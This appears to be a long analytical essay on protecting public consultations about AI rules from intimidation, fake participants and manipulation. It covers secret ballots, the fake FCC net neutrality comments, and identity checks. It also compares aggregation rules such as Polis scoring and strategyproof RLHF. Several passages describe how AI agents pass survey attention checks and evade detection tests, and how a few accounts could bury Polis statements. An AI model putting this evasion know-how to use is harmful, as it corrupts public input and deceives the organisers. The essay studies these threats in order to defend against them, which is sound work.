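Deliberation depends on people giving reasons that others can examine. A member who votes in secret can argue for one rule and vote for another out of spite or self-interest, and never has to explain why. John Stuart Mill opposed the secret ballot on similar grounds in the nineteenth century. He thought a vote is power over other people, so voters should have to answer for how they use it.

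One reply is that the discussion can be open and the vote secret. The groups that Karpowitz and colleagues studied had to talk for at least five minutes before a secret ballot. On average they talked for just over 25, about the needs of the poor, incentives to work and the fairness of taxes, so the ballot evidently didn't stop people from giving reasons. But the experiment had no groups that voted publicly, so it can't show whether such groups would have reasoned better.

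The reply is convincing about the vote, because members of a citizens' assembly have no constituents who need to see their voting record, and a public vote lets whoever made the threats check whether they worked. But it doesn't answer the whole objection, since a frightened member who votes freely may still have kept her reasons to herself. Organisers can collect anonymous written arguments and have facilitators present them, or ask members to argue for randomly assigned positions. A member can then make the case for an unpopular rule without anyone knowing whether she believes it. She may argue it badly, and nobody can question whoever wrote an anonymous note, but weak arguments for a view are still better than none.

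### Choosing a method for public input on AI

For an assembly, the best combination is open discussion in facilitated small groups, a secret ballot on every recommendation, and private surveys at sign-up and again before and after the discussion. List experiments and randomised response are of little use there. With 40 members, the die used in randomised response adds a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, even if the aim is only to learn what those 40 people think. That is far too imprecise for a vote as close as the one in Snohomish County, where a proposal failed by one vote.

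An online survey on AI should ask most questions directly and anonymously. Few people have a reason to lie about whether a chatbot should label its guesses, and the extra noise from indirect questioning would do more harm than the bias. A voting site should also hide the running totals from participants until they have voted.

Randomised response is worth considering for the few questions where an honest answer could be dangerous, such as whether a chatbot should criticise the respondent's own government. With 1,000 people and support near 42.5%, rolling a die gives a more accurate figure than a direct question whose hidden bias exceeds about 1.8 points, if people follow the instructions. Respondents should use a real die at home, because a frightened person has no reason to trust one on the developer's website. The survey should start with a practice question. A list experiment is easier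 to answer and fewer people refuse it, but it needs several thousand participants, more than the AI exercises so far have had.

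## Fake participants and covert influence

An anonymous survey lets a frightened person answer honestly, but it also makes fake participants harder to catch, because organisers who can't identify respondents can't tell when one person has answered forty times.

Outsiders can distort a result in three main ways. One actor can pose as many participants, by hand, through a hired firm or with AI. An organised group can send real supporters to flood a process that anyone may join. Or someone can secretly influence existing participants, by persuading them under a false identity or by paying them. An identity check stops most fake participants, but it doesn't stop a group from sending real supporters or reveal a bribe.

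| Threat | Design most at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One actor posing as many | Online votes and paid online surveys | Nobody meets the participants |
| Real people mobilised to flood the process | Online votes open to anyone | Whoever has the link can vote |
| Covert persuasion or bribery | Citizens' assemblies | Each member holds a large share of the vote and serves for weeks |

### The net neutrality comments

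In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021).

Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fakes, or about 50 cents each. The campaign hired companies that collect consumers' contact details for marketing. These companies copied names and addresses they already held and said the people had agreed to join. One used details stolen in a data breach.

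On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality, and investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million. The fakes were split almost evenly, with about 9.3 million for the rules and 8.5 million against, but they still hid what real people thought. If 75% of the 4 million genuine comments supported the rules, adding the fakes would reduce apparent support to about 56%.

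The fraud came to light because the FCC published commenters' names. In May 2017, dozens of Americans said someone had used their identities without consent, and some had never heard of net neutrality, according to Gizmodo. Twenty-seven of them signed an open letter to the FCC's chairman. The Attorney General's office began to investigate, but by November the FCC had refused to give investigators information they considered critical, the Madison County Courier reported. The full findings were not released until 2021, long after the repeal.

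In an anonymous vote on AI rules, people can't expose fake participants by finding their own names. This was true of Anthropic's exercise, because the researchers held no names. But publishing names also harmed the people who were impersonated. A year later, the FCC's website still showed their names and addresses beside opinions they had never expressed.

The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million, and three more later paid $615,000, according to Fox Business' *'Secret campaign' used thousands of New Yorkers' identities without consent*. A company that wanted to influence public input on AI could likewise pay for "public support" and not ask how its contractor obtained it.

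An agency is supposed to weigh the arguments in comments, not count them, so 8.5 million copies should have had little effect. But the campaign's internal documents suggest that its organisers expected the number to matter, since they wanted to give the chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. An online vote would be easier to manipulate because its result depends on the number of responses.

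### Crowds of real people

Not all mass comments are fraudulent. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, distinguishes fraud from campaigns in which organisations get their supporters to send identical or nearly identical letters. The Conference, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommends in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) that they use software to remove duplicates and encourage groups to send one letter with many signatures. This suits a consultation because the agency can read the letter once without missing any arguments.

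AI makes duplicates harder to spot because it can word every letter differently. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7 to 5 against a plan to phase out gas appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing it. Most items before the board attract fewer than ten comments, according to Canary Media. Government Technology reported that the comments opposing the plan came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

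The regulator's staff wrote to about 175 of the senders to ask whether they had sent a comment. Five replied, and three said they had not, Planning Magazine reported. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false, and people whose names had been misused may have been more likely to reply. The regulator did not conclude that AI had written the comments. Real residents may have sent many of them by pressing a button, which would make this an ordinary campaign that used better software.

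Organisers of a public vote on AI face the same uncertainty, and even resolving it would only partly help them. Suppose a trade union, a church or a group of a chatbot's devoted users sends 5,000 members to vote on the chatbot's rules. They are real people expressing their own opinions, so deleting their votes would be unfair, but the total no longer represents the country. Organisers can limit the damage by choosing whom to invite, or by using a vote-counting method that is less affected by large groups voting together.

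### AI respondents in paid surveys

Paid surveys limit who can answer, but they usually draw on people who signed up online. The political scientist Sean Westwood built a program to test whether AI could pass as one of these people for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). The program gave an AI model, usually OpenAI's o4-mini, an invented person's age, sex, race, education, income, state and party. It also kept a record of earlier answers so that later ones stayed consistent. Westwood used one general prompt of about 500 words and repeated each main test 300 times, each with a new invented person.

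Survey companies use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, to catch people who click without reading. Westwood tested the program on 20 of these checks, and it made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Other checks use tasks that are easy for AI but hard for people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The program declined 97.7% of these. It was less convincing on state capitals, naming about three-quarters of them, more than a typical American could.

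Westwood then told the program to favour one side. In ordinary runs it named China as America's main military rival 86.3% of the time, but adding one sentence that told it never to be negative about China cut this to 11.7%. When he told it to favour a political party, its answers about candidates changed but its stated party did not, so an organiser who checked only the sample's mix of Democrats and Republicans would not have detected the manipulation.

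Few such respondents would be needed to change a close result. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential election, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 added votes for the other candidate would overturn it.

An attacker doesn't need an expensive model either. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, tested three small models that anyone can download. They ran each model 200 times on a survey they had built, and every run passed the attention checks on both question pages. All 600 runs took about three hours on a single computer. Because these models run on the user's own machine, no AI company can detect the misuse and stop it.

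Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that the program never had to join a survey company's panel and stay on it, which is harder than passing a survey. Companies such as Prolific keep a history of each respondent, check devices and look for accounts that behave alike. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their objection about panels is sound. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would need accounts and would have to be picked for the right survey.

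It is less clear how hard it is to get accounts. Litman, a researcher interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, found a worldwide industry of people who fill in surveys for money, often while lying about which country they are in. He also found people buying and selling worker identification numbers for Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. Someone who buys an account also gets its history, which a new account would lack.

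### How common they are

Prolific funded one of two studies that tried to measure how many AI respondents paid surveys already contain. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as AI, but about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. In an earlier trial, Prolific's detector identified all 125 AI-completed surveys and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood points out that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and has not let outsiders test the detector.

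The independent study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), gives higher figures. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, so they knew the respondents were human. Several tests were useless because many humans failed them. Five worked well. Some of these measured how respondents typed, while others used hidden instructions that only software would read. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, while every commercial AI agent working alone failed at least one.

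Zhang and colleagues then ran the tests on seven online platforms.

| Source of respondents | Number tested | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

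MTurk's rate is clearly higher than any other. The differences between the other neighbouring rows could be due to chance because the samples are small, and Prolific's rate is not statistically distinguishable from that of the people tested in person. A failure doesn't prove that an AI agent answered, since someone at home may paste text from elsewhere. The people tested in person had less opportunity to do this. That difference and Prolific's choice to recruit only people with high approval ratings may each explain part of the gap between the two studies. Both studies found that the problem was by far the worst on MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

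The tests also caught every agent that six independent experts had built without knowing the tests. But an agent whose builder knew the tests and could practise on them escaped every time, although the builder did not try to evade one of the five tests. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore think such agents are unlikely to be common yet. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, find this less reassuring because AI agents are quickly getting cheaper.

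### Surveys about AI are an unusual target

The cost deters only people who fake survey responses for the payment. Suppose 48% of the public support a rule and a survey collects 1,000 responses. If 39 of them come from fake participants who all support the rule, the rule gets a majority (0.48 × 961 + 39 = 500.3). Running the undetectable agent 39 times would cost about $243. Buying accounts and building the agent would add to that, but the total would still be small for a company or government that cared how a widely used chatbot behaves.

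Survey results on AI can be skewed even when nobody is attacking the survey. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. Answers to other questions about AI may be skewed in the same direction, so a developer could conclude that the public is more relaxed about AI than it is.

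Some of those who fail the tests are presumably real people who use AI for everything, including surveys, and whose relaxed views on AI are sincere. Removing them would bias the result the other way. False alarms can also outnumber the agents caught. If 10 of 1,000 respondents are AI agents and the tests wrongly flag 2.4% of the rest, the organisers will remove about 24 people along with the 10 agents. Publishing the result both with and without the flagged responses would be sensible.

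Survey participants may also use AI to write their answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on a major platform had used AI to answer open-ended questions, and that AI-generated answers resembled one another more than human ones did. The paper also reports that patterns across all of a person's answers can reveal AI use that a single answer doesn't. In a survey like OpenAI's, where participants write their own criteria for a good reply, a third of the criteria could come partly from existing chatbots. A developer that trained on those criteria would then be training its model partly on older models' answers.

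AI-written answers can also misrepresent particular groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study of deliberately simulated respondents, found that such respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. If fake participants claim to belong to a minority that threats have driven out, the survey may fill its quota with exaggerated versions of that minority's views. Weighting makes this worse because each fake member of an underrepresented group counts as more than one person.

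### Secretly influencing real participants

Fake accounts are of little use against an assembly that meets in person. An attacker would do better to change members' minds, perhaps by having an AI talk to them under a false identity.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which people who held a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief discussed it with an AI. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought it was a human expert. The conversations weakened the beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups. An AI posing as a human expert might therefore be as persuasive as one that admits it is an AI, and labeling an AI may do little to weaken its influence.

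The experiment had selective dropout. Of the people assigned to the supposed expert, 47.5% left before the end, compared with 42.7% of those assigned to an AI. The researchers repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and reached the same conclusion. This assumption is cautious because it shrinks the estimated effect. If the people who finish move by 10 points on average and 45% leave, the estimated effect for everyone is 5.5 points.

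The results apply only loosely to an assembly. The AI in the experiment argued against beliefs that conflict with the evidence, but facts alone can't settle whether a chatbot should discuss abortion with a teenager, because that question is partly about values. The participants also heard only one side, in a single conversation, with nobody to consult. An assembly member can discuss a suspicious claim with others at the table and ask an expert about it the following weekend.

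But an assembly also gives the attacker advantages. It may last five weeks, long enough for many conversations, and a member who finds an argument convincing will repeat it to others, who won't know where it came from. A small average effect can also change the result of a close vote. In Snohomish County, one proposal failed by one vote. If all 29 members voted, six opposed it. If secret conversations had a 10% chance of winning over each of the six, the chance of winning over at least one would have been 47% (1 − 0.9⁶).

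Researchers could measure this directly by recruiting two or more mock assemblies, having consenting members of some assemblies hold one-sided conversations with an AI between sessions, and comparing the final votes. They would need to assign whole assemblies at random, since persuaded members also influence the others.

Coordinated accounts could also influence members by making one opinion look more popular than it is, which sometimes leads people who disagree to go quiet. Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest that a group of AI accounts may be detectable because copies of the same agent resemble one another more than people do. Each message can look normal even when the whole collection looks too uniform. Westwood's program shows that this uniformity can be missing, since it gave every invented person a different background and produced varied answers. Accounts with a shared purpose still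 have to agree on the question they were set up to influence, so organisers should look for agreement there before comparing writing styles.

Bribery is harder to detect but can be made less attractive. A secret ballot held in person prevents members from proving how they voted, so a briber can't tell whether the bribe worked. An online vote lacks this protection because a participant can show someone the screen. Requiring assembly members to report outside contact also helps, because it gives them an easy reason to refuse such contact.

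### Letters, meetings and identity checks

Mailing invitations to randomly chosen addresses is the best single defence against fake participants. Westwood thinks surveys that recruit this way are probably immune to AI respondents, because nobody can volunteer. An attacker would have to steal letters or persuade recipients to hand over their codes. But recipients can still ask a chatbot for the answers, and letters miss people without a stable address.

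Random invitations also limit mobilisation but don't eliminate it. Suppose 5,000 of Snohomish County's 870,000 residents belong to a campaign, and each of the 15,250 letters reaches one resident at random. About 88 letters reach campaigners. If half of them volunteer, compared with 3% of everyone else, the pool contains 44 campaigners and about 455 other people. A fair lottery would give the campaign between three and four of the 40 seats on average, while a number proportional to its share of the population would be well under one. If the county had let anyone apply, the campaign could have supplied more than 90% of the pool.

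Meeting in person makes it almost impossible for one actor to fill several seats. It also costs far more than a survey, excludes some people who can't travel, and lets members see and recognise one another. An online exercise could get part of the benefit by inviting a random sample of participants to a short video call. A call would now be weaker evidence than a meeting because people are already trying to fool such checks with fake video, according to Tchernichovski and Jacoby, who expect faking it to stay expensive.

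Checking identity documents prevents one person from joining repeatedly under the same name, and catches volunteers who lie about their age or address to improve their chances of selection. Zhang and colleagues checked how the platforms with low failure rates sign people up, and concluded that their procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. Verasight, a survey company, had argued in response to Westwood that the problem could be solved (*Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”*, 2025). 8.6% of its respondents failed the later test, still significantly more than among the people tested in person.

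Strict identity matching can make survey data less accurate. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three ways of screening 11,114 American respondents: trap questions, a commercial screening system, and matching people to a national file of registered voters. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no method solved the problem reliably. Matching to the voter file increased error because it also removed genuine respondents. The match required names and contact details, so it could exclude members of the public who had never registered, had recently moved or preferred not to give a name.

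Checking a random sample of participants afterwards takes less work than checking everyone. If 5% of participants are fake and the organisers verify 60 people chosen at random, they will find at least one fake about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But this requires people to respond, and the air quality regulator heard from only five of about 175. Organisers should therefore ask participants at sign-up to agree to a follow-up, and treat silence as a warning sign but not as proof that a participant is fake.

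### Proving that someone is a person

Organisers mainly need to know that each participant is a real person who votes only once. They don't always need to know who that person is. Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that lets people show a website that they are real without giving a name. Before granting one, an issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential from it.

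The credential relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. The participant's phone proves to the voting site that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. To prevent repeat voting, the phone can also produce a code that stays the same for that person on that site but differs on every other site. The site rejects any code it has already received, and nobody can use the codes to track the person across sites.

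Some systems already use biometrics to check that nobody enrols twice. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes one that scans irises and another that scans faces in three dimensions. Users cannot replace a stolen iris pattern as they could a stolen password, so they have to place a lot of trust in whoever runs these systems.

The issuer of a credential promises only that it has not given the same person two credentials, so if a voting site accepts three issuers, one person may be able to vote three times. People can also sell or lend their credentials, and a credential doesn't show whether its holder or a chatbot chose the answers. Credentials are therefore most useful against an attacker who wants thousands of votes and would need credentials from many real people, while an attacker who needs only 39 votes might find enough people willing to sell.

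### When checks frighten people away

All these checks require participants to prove something, and the people with the most to fear will be the least willing to do so. Tchernichovski and Jacoby write, "Every increment of verification is an increment of surveillance." They expect that undocumented workers, political minorities and anyone else with reason to avoid a registry will refuse biometric checks. In the American census trial, a single question about citizenship made some immigrant households less likely to respond, which suggests that this concern is justified.

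Identity checks can make a result less accurate if they drive away real participants. Suppose 1,000 real people vote online on a rule protecting a religious minority, and 52% support it. Support is 80% among the 200 voters who belong to the minority and 45% among the other 800. Fifty fake participants vote against the rule, which lowers measured support to 49.5% (520 ÷ 1,050). An identity check would remove all 50, but if it also drives away half the minority voters, whatever their views, measured support falls to 48.9% (440 ÷ 900). In this example, the check improves accuracy only if there are more than about 63 fake participants.

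Group weights can still restore the figure to 52% if the minority members who refuse the check think like those who stay, but no weighting can correct for 50 fakes that the organisers can't identify. This is a reason to combine verification with weighting.

The usual reply to the privacy objection is to divide the work between two bodies. One checks identities and gives each eligible person a code. The other collects the answers and accepts each code once, but never learns any names. Someone who steals records from only one body therefore can't tell who gave which answers.

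Splitting the records between two bodies protects participants from a leak or a curious employee, but it may not protect them from a government that can order both bodies to hand over their records. If the first body keeps a list of who received which code, anyone with both sets of records can link people to their answers. Zero-knowledge proofs remove this link, although visit times, network addresses and detailed demographic answers may still identify people. Neither body should therefore keep information it doesn't need, and where the danger is serious, the two should be in different countries.

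A list of participants' names can put them in danger even without their answers. If an issuer provides credentials only for a vote on whether chatbots should criticise the government, everyone on its list has shown an interest in the question. A credential that people also use for banking or shopping reveals much less. In a repressive country, the issuer would usually be the government, which could refuse credentials to its critics or create extra ones for its own staff.

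Complete separation also makes fraud harder to repair. Ireland's assembly could remove seven improperly recruited members because it knew who they were. Suppose an online vote shows 52% support for a rule among 1,000 participants, and the issuer then discovers that it gave 50 credentials to fake people. If nobody can link credentials to votes, the organisers can't remove those 50 votes. They know only that support among the 950 real people was between 49.5% and 54.7%, depending on how the fakes voted, so they can't tell whether a majority supported the rule.

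## Counting votes when a group has been thinned out or flooded

Organisers can't always identify fake votes or bring back people who left because of threats. How much damage remains depends on the aggregation rule, the formula that combines individual votes or ratings into a collective result.

### The score that Polis uses

Polis, the voting site that Anthropic used, ranks statements by how well they do in every opinion group, so that a large group can't win just by outnumbering a small one. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and divides them into clusters. For each cluster it estimates the chance that a random member agrees with a statement, then multiplies the estimates:

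score = product over clusters of (agreeing votes + 1) ÷ (votes cast + 2).

This is the formula in *Group Informed Consensus* by The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues use the same formula in *The Structure of Bridging* (2026) and checked their version against official Polis scores. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted. A "pass" counts as a vote cast, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

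Suppose 54 of the 60 people in cluster A agree with a statement, but 5 of the 20 in cluster B do. The estimates are 55/62 and 6/22, and the score is about 0.24. Then threats drive out 16 members of B, leaving four, of whom one agrees. If the software merges these four into A, 55 of 64 people agree and the score rises to 56/66, or about 0.85. Nobody has changed their mind, but the statement now appears to have consensus because most of B has gone. Anthropic's exercise had an effective cut-off of 0.723, according to Huang and colleagues, so the statement would have been rejected before the threats but included in the constitution after them.

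A merger into one cluster is a simplification, because the software looks for between two and five clusters, according to *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations. If it split the remaining 64 people into two equal clusters over some other disagreement, and 28 people agreed in one cluster and 27 in the other, the score would be about 0.70. That is nearly three times the original score but just short of Anthropic's cut-off.

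If the four remaining members of B kept their own cluster, the score would be only 0.30, so most of the damage comes from losing the cluster. The timing of the threats therefore matters. Polis clusters everyone who has cast at least seven votes, so people who quit halfway still help define their group on later statements, but people whom threats keep away from the start do not.

The clusters are also less stable than they look on a published map. Each time Polis updates them, it starts from the previous ones, so the result can depend on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff recomputed the clusters from the final votes in 112 conversations and got the same number of clusters in only 70. The number of clusters matters for any fixed cut-off, because a statement with 86% support in every cluster scores about 0.74 with two clusters and 0.47 with five.

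Blair and colleagues tested the Polis score on an experiment from the 2007 French presidential election in which 2,836 voters could approve several candidates. The centrist François Bayrou had 47% approval, but the score ranked him 11th of 12. The researchers' own two measures ranked him first. These measures divide voters by their opinion of each candidate in turn and average the results, rather than relying on one set of clusters.

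They then deleted votes at random. Once fewer than half remained, the Polis ranking differed noticeably from the ranking based on all the votes, while the new measures remained fairly stable. Real Polis data are much sparser than that. In one public collection, the median conversation has 15.5% of the possible votes. But random deletion is a milder test than intimidation, and the experiment did not test deliberately removing one side.

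A few fake accounts can also influence which statements real participants see. Polis picks each person's next statement at random, giving more weight to statements that have attracted agreement and few passes. Under the formula that Gelauff took from the source code, a statement with ten agreeing votes gets 121 times the weight of one with ten disagreeing votes, other things being equal. Passes lower the weight even more, and a statement with five early passes has about 1/1,300 of the weight it would have had after five agreements. Someone with five accounts could bury a new statement this way, and few people would then see it to vote it back up. A software bug gave all statements equal weight from March 2025 to July 2026, which would have prevented this attack during that period.

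### Mean and median ratings in a flood

Surveys often ask for ratings, and organisers then have to choose an average. Fake participants can move the median (the middle rating when all are sorted) more than the mean, even though the median has a reputation for resisting manipulation. Suppose 100 people rate a proposed rule from 0 to 10, and 40 give it a 2 while 60 give it an 8. The mean is 5.6 and the median is 8. If 30 fake participants then rate it 0, the mean falls to 4.3 and the median to 2.

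As long as genuine ratings outnumber fake ones, the median is guaranteed to stay between the lowest and highest genuine rating. It did so here, since 40 real people gave the rule a 2. But the median can still move a long way within that range. Thirty fakes at one end shift it 15 places along the genuine ratings, sorted from lowest to highest. If most people had chosen something between 5 and 7, that shift would hardly matter. In a divided group, a few more fakes can move the median abruptly from one side's rating to the other's. Here, 19 fake zeros leave it at 8, and 21 bring it down to 2.

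Every fake rating moves the mean a little. Statisticians distrust the mean because a single absurd rating on an open-ended scale could move it anywhere, but a scale from 0 to 10 limits this effect. The mean also reflects how strongly people feel. If the 40 opponents had all given a 0 instead of a 2, the mean would have been 4.8 and the median still 8. For a contested question on a short scale, the mean is probably safer than the median, and a chart of all the ratings is better than either.

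### Capping what each voter can change

Another approach is to limit each voter's effect directly. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) worked out how to do this in *Robust Sparse Voting* for cases where there are far more items than anyone can rate. One co-author belongs to the association behind Tournesol, a site where volunteers judge which online videos deserve recommending. Such a site is bound to have some videos that no honest voter has rated, and a single malicious voter can set the median for those videos.

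Their requirement, which they call Lipschitz resilience, is that removing any one voter changes no item's score by more than a chosen amount, L. A group of F attackers can then move a score by at most F × L. Neither the mean nor the median meets this requirement. A modified median does, which picks the score z that minimises

z² ÷ (2L) + the sum of |z − rating| over all voters.

The second term alone would give the ordinary median. The first term pulls the score towards zero, a neutral rating, and has less effect as more people vote.

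In the example of the 100 ratings, if 5 is neutral, an 8 becomes +3 and a 2 becomes −3. With L at 0.1, the score is 0.1 × (60 − 40) = 2 above neutral, or 7 on the original scale. Adding the 30 fake ratings changes it to 0.1 × (60 − 70) = −1, or 4. This three-point drop is the maximum permitted and half the drop in the ordinary median. The result still changes from approval to disapproval, because the cap limits the size of the change and a close result can flip within that limit.

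The modified median has a drawback for items that few people rate. If only ten accounts rate a statement and all give it an 8, the modified median is 6, whether the accounts belong to ten members of a small religious community or to one person.

Allouah and colleagues built this median into a full voting system called Mehestan. People use scales differently (one reviewer's 6 is another's 9), so Mehestan first compares how different voters rated the same items and adjusts their ratings to a common scale. The main theorem states that Mehestan keeps the cap and also recovers the right scores if everyone has the same underlying preferences. It requires every two voters to have rated at least two of the same items and to have told them apart. Each item also needs more than

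(8 ÷ L) × (largest gap between true scores ÷ smallest gap)²

voters. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the gaps are 4 and 1, so an L of 0.1 calls for more than 1,280 voters per item. That is more people than took part in Anthropic's whole exercise. Halving L doubles the number. The computation can also become heavy, since the time it takes may grow with the square of both the number of voters and the number of items.

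The theorem covers only unanimous preferences. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no system with such a cap can guarantee recovering preferences that only a majority holds. In their experiments with 150 simulated voters, the cap helped against malicious voters and did little harm when there were none. But all the honest voters shared one set of preferences, so the experiments can't show how Mehestan would treat an honest minority.

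### Rules that take away the reward for lying

Real participants can also distort a result by exaggerating. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get an outcome they like better by misstating their preferences. Researchers have recently applied this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, to which labels are added here. The first rater cares only about frankness and the second only about politeness. Answer A scores 1/2 on both qualities, while answer B scores 3/4 on frankness and 0 on politeness. If both raters are honest, A wins by a total of 1 to 3/4. But if the first rater pretends to dislike politeness as much as he likes frankness, his reported value for A drops to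 0. The totals become 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B, so his preferred answer wins. In the worst case, one rater who misreports his preferences can make a model trained by an existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the whole group.

A strategyproof method would prevent this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any such method has a worst case in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must essentially either follow one fixed person's preferences or choose between two fixed options.

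They avoid the worst case by adding assumptions. Each rater's satisfaction must be a weighted sum of known qualities, and a developer must be able to adjust each quality without affecting the others. The second assumption is strong, since making a chatbot franker often makes it less polite. Their method estimates how much each rater values each quality and takes the median for each. It then picks the model that does best in the least favourable case, given the possible error in the estimates. If there are d qualities and each rater makes n comparisons, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves it. This holds only if the comparisons cover the range of things the model might do.

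The loss in total satisfaction is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold.

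The method assumes that the raters represent the population, and selective dropout undermines that assumption. Strategyproofness stops one person from gaining by lying, but an attacker with 30 accounts doesn't need to lie, because he can have all 30 report his true preferences.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study simpler strategyproof rules, again assuming that satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features. One rule settles each question by a separate vote. Another, random dictatorship, picks a participant at random for each question and does what that person would choose. Lying can't help, because a participant's answer matters only when it decides the outcome.

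Both rules ignore how much people care. Suppose a kind of joke would give 95 people one point of enjoyment each and hurt the other five by 100 points each. A majority vote allows the joke, and random dictatorship allows it 95% of the time, although the joke does far more harm than good. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from random dictatorship has no upper limit in such cases. They did not find this pattern in their four sets of real preferences, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

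They also show that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's choices without recording who made them, works on average like picking a random rater for each question. This holds if the mix of questions is the same in use as in training. A group's influence is then its share of the raters. In the Polis example, cluster B's influence would fall from 25% before the threats to about 6% afterwards.

Under this account, raters who never make random errors have nothing to gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), however, cites work showing that standard preference learning can act like a Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank, and that raters can then gain by misreporting. The two results rest on different assumptions, and a developer can't rely on the ones under which raters gain nothing by lying.

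### Telling a minority from an attack

A rule that uses only the votes must treat ten fake participants the same as ten real people who cast identical votes. If it gives less weight to unusual votes to stop the fakes, it also gives less weight to the minority. If it gives small groups extra protection, anyone who can imitate a small group gets that protection too. No formula can remove this conflict without information about who cast the votes.

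When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out highly inconsistent raters in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's judgement of what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent raters don't necessarily have unusual views, and some of those removed were probably just careless. But a developer who cleans data this way is making decisions about values, intentionally or not. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists removal for "too many unexpected responses" among the choices developers face, and finds that their technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all.

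Raters can manipulate schemes that use past answers to decide whom to trust. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) shows that under Hedge, a standard scheme that lowers the weight of raters with larger errors, a rater with a strong preference can gain more weight by exaggerating it.

A supermajority requirement instead protects the status quo. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes work by Shahaf and colleagues on how large a majority must be to stop fake voters from forcing through a change. If a share s of all votes is fake and every fake voter supports the change, the change should need more than (1 + s)/2 of the vote, so that at least half the real voters must want it. With 10% fakes, the threshold is 55%. Once fakes reach a third of the vote, the threshold is two-thirds, and even unanimous real voters can't pass anything the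 fakes oppose. A supermajority suits a developer whose existing rules are tolerable. It does little for a minority that those rules already treat badly, and nothing about dissenters who have been driven out.

### Four ways to protect a group

Organisers who know which group each participant belongs to have more options. The table applies four of these options to the statement from the Polis example, which 74% of the original 80 people supported. After 16 members of group B leave, plain support among those who remain rises to 86%.

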